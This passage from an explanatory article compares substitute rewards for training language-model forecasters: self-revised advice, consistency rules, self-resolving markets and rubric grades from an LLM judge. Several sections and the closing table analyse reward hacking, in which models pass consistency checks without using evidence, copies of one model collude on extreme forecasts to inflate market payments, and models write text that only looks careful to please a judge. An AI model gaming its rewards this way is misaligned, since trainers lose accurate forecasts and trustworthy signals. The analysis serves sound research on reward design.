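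Using a model's later forecasts as the reward would even allow training on questions without precise criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. The model would then be learning to predict its own later opinion, and its errors would never be corrected against a real outcome.

The closest experiment uses written advice instead of a numerical reward. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that forecasts the same open question several times. After each new forecast, it compares its notes with the earlier ones and may revise a short list of advice on what to track, which evidence to check and when to stay uncertain. The list can't contain predicted answers or facts about the event. When the question resolves, the system checks the advice against the outcome.

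Milkyway did well on the FutureX and FutureWorld tests, and a controlled comparison indicates that the gains came from the revised advice rather than from repeated forecasting alone. So returning to an open question can reveal useful mistakes. But the model itself never changes, and Wei and colleagues don't separately measure whether the advice helps on other questions.

### Forecasts that must fit together

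If a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, we know before the election that it has made a mistake, because the chances can't add up to more than 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests forecasters against ten such rules. For example, the chance that a party wins, multiplied by the chance that it raises taxes if it wins, must equal the chance that it does both.

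They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, that profit is

> −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero if a and b add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which the study uses as its threshold for failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057 because the measure is stricter near the extremes. A trainer could use the negative of this profit as a reward.

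The study compared the inconsistency of several 2024 models with their Brier scores. A positive correlation between the two means the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probabilities, as in the tax example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
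| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because stronger models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the bottom row. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical testing, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. They asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest set that obeyed a consistency rule. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts increasingly consistent with that rule, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency with other rules.

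The arithmetic suggests why. Changing the election forecasts from 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% improves the average Brier score by only 0.01, whoever wins. If one party really has a 95% chance, the consistent 50% answer still scores 0.2025 worse on average than the correct forecast of 95% and 5%. The rule only requires the two answers to add up to 100%, so a forecaster can satisfy it without knowing which party is ahead.

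A consistent forecaster can therefore be badly wrong. A model that puts the risk of a recession at 5% when it is really 40% passes every check if it correctly derives all its other economic forecasts from that number. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes three of the ten checks, and they warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks, but haven't trained a model this way.

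Asking related questions can still help a model notice what it has missed. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting*, the winner of a Metaculus competition for AI systems had its model consider additional possibilities. For example, if asked whether GDP would first fall in the autumn, the model also considered winter and summer. This method uses consistency to improve the reasoning, but forecasts are still scored on accuracy.

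### Other forecasters

Trainers could also score a model against other forecasters' predictions. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, people predict the forecasts of another skilled group and are rewarded for getting close. If both groups expect the other to think carefully, the best way to predict the other's answer may be to work out the correct one. But a forecaster with unusual information scores higher by ignoring it, since the other group probably doesn't have it.

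Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address this by letting later forecasters see the earlier answers:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every previous forecast and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The final forecast r replaces the outcome. A forecaster who changes the market's probability from u to q receives r ln(q/u) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − u)).
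4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.061 if it closes at 70% and loses 0.020 if it closes back at 50%. Forecasters therefore gain by sharing honest information if later forecasters take it into account.

Forecasters could also try to mislead those who come after them, because agreement on an extreme answer pays better than agreement on an uncertain one. The flat fee addresses this by ensuring that nobody's pay depends on a later forecast unless enough new information has reached the market in between to outweigh their influence. If everyone has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the bound in Srinivasan and colleagues guarantees that one person's influence is below one percentage point only after 45 more forecasters. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough.

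They prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it if everyone else is honest. The proof requires that forecasters are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent given the outcome. The market also has other equilibria. For example, if it opens at 50% and everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, the payments are the same as for honest forecasts.

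Srinivasan and colleagues haven't tested the market on people, and they describe the experiments on related methods, including reciprocal scoring, as few, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares self-resolving markets to a bubble with no underlying value. It also doesn't accept one apparent success as evidence for them, a market on scientific replications that predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organizers settled that market on its final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected real results to decide their pay. The equilibrium proof partly answers the bubble objection by showing that honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that forecasters would choose honesty over the alternatives.

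The independence assumption fails most clearly if all the forecasters are copies of one model. Suppose the true chance is 60%, three rollouts answer 70%, 80% and 90%, and the trainer rewards each for being close to their average. The 80% answer gets the highest reward, so training moves the others toward it. The answers are then still about 20 points too high, and the trainer can no longer see the disagreement that might have been a sign of the error.

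A self-resolving market among copies could perform worse. Apart from the flat fees, the total payment depends only on where the market opens and closes. If it opens at 50%, the total is 0.020 when it closes at 60% but 0.637 when it closes at 99%. Human strangers would find it hard to agree on 99% in advance, but copies share everything they learned in training. If the trainer rewards each market's total payment, they could all learn to forecast 99% from the first trade onward. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, but the copy that first moves the market to 99% still earns the full 0.637.

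Giving each copy different articles would bring the setup closer to the theory, but people or unrelated models would be better reference forecasters. A copy with next month's news would also be better, and using one would turn the method into a later-forecast reward.

### Grades for reasoning

A trainer can also grade how the model reached its forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 that searches the web. The model regularly writes down its evidence, current probabilities and next steps, then deletes the raw search results and continues from these notes. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the research without knowing the outcome.

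The grade covers the search, the evidence, the inference, the probability and the notes. Each part has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. The reward is the points earned divided by 30, so 24 points give 0.8. A serious fault, such as an invented fact or a forecast for the wrong date, replaces the whole reward with −1.

The grades don't depend on outcomes, so Chai and colleagues could train on questions that were still open, which let the model search the live web without finding the answer. They first trained the model to imitate examples of the research procedure, then used the grades as rewards on 680 questions. The table shows Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket.

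| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With notes, no training | Not tested | 0.193 |
| With notes, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then graded training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| The same, then graded training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | Not tested | 0.134 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the graded training. The notes lowered the score by 0.028 and imitation lowered it by another 0.031, while training on the grades lowered it by a further 0.015 with PPO and only 0.002 with GRPO. Confirming a gain of 0.015 would take more than 200 questions even in favorable conditions, according to the formula used earlier. The 0.041 gain from PPO on ForecastBench is more convincing.

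Without the notes, the pattern reversed. Graded training with PPO worsened the original model's Polymarket score to 0.238, while GRPO improved it to 0.162. Chai and colleagues attribute the PPO result to having one grade for the whole forecast instead of one per stage, but this doesn't explain why GRPO helped. Their comparison has no model trained on outcomes, so it can't show whether grades or outcomes work better as rewards.

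Grading can encourage a model to read a question's rules, as one forecast shows. Asked whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week, the PPO model found a high of $189.33 and answered 98%. Its reasoning then applied the rule that only prices after the market's creation counted, and it lowered its answer to 45%. The question resolved No. An outcome reward would also have favored the lower answer, but it couldn't have singled out reading the rules as the useful step.

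Good reasoning may be less closely linked to good forecasts than the method assumes. Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasts that other leading models made on 30 questions, and found that those with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. It could equally mean that the errors they looked for hardly affect accuracy, in which case rewarding models for avoiding them wouldn't help much. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

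They also prove that grades can reduce noise without changing what training rewards on average, provided each grade equals the change in the expected final reward during that stage. An imperfect grade still gives a better estimate if its error is small enough. But the rubric's points aren't fitted to outcomes, so the theorem doesn't establish that these grades meet either condition. A judge can see that 95% is too high for weak evidence, but can't easily tell whether 60% or 70% is right.

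A model can also learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. The prompt instructs GLM-5.2 not to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's own vocabulary, but responses were still 14% longer after graded training with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The extra length may be useful thinking, and the better scores suggest that some of it was, but a model exploiting the judge would probably write more too. Training lasted only about 136 updates, which left little time for the model to learn to exploit the judge.

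The rubric accepts market odds as a basis for a probability, so the model may also have learned to look them up. In one forecast, the GRPO model explicitly used a high Polymarket price when it raised its answer from 4% to 94%. Testing the model without market prices in its search results would show how much of the gain depends on them.

### Comparing the substitutes

The table compares these rewards with a correctly resolved outcome. Variance here means how much the reward for the same forecast changes by chance.

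| What the forecast is scored against | Delay | Variance | Bias | How a model or trader could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Until the event resolves | High | None | Hard with a sealed resolver |
| Market price | None | Low | Errors that traders share | Push the price in a thin market |
| Later forecast | Days to months per step | Medium | Errors that later forecasts repeat | Never change the forecast, if the target isn't fixed |
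| Consistency rules | None | Low | Can be large, since consistent forecasts can all be wrong | Give answers that fit together without using evidence |
| Other forecasters | Minutes for models, days for people | Low to medium | Errors that the group shares, worst among copies | Agree on an extreme answer |
| Reasoning grade | Minutes | Depends on the judge | Whatever the judge wrongly prefers | Write text that only looks careful |
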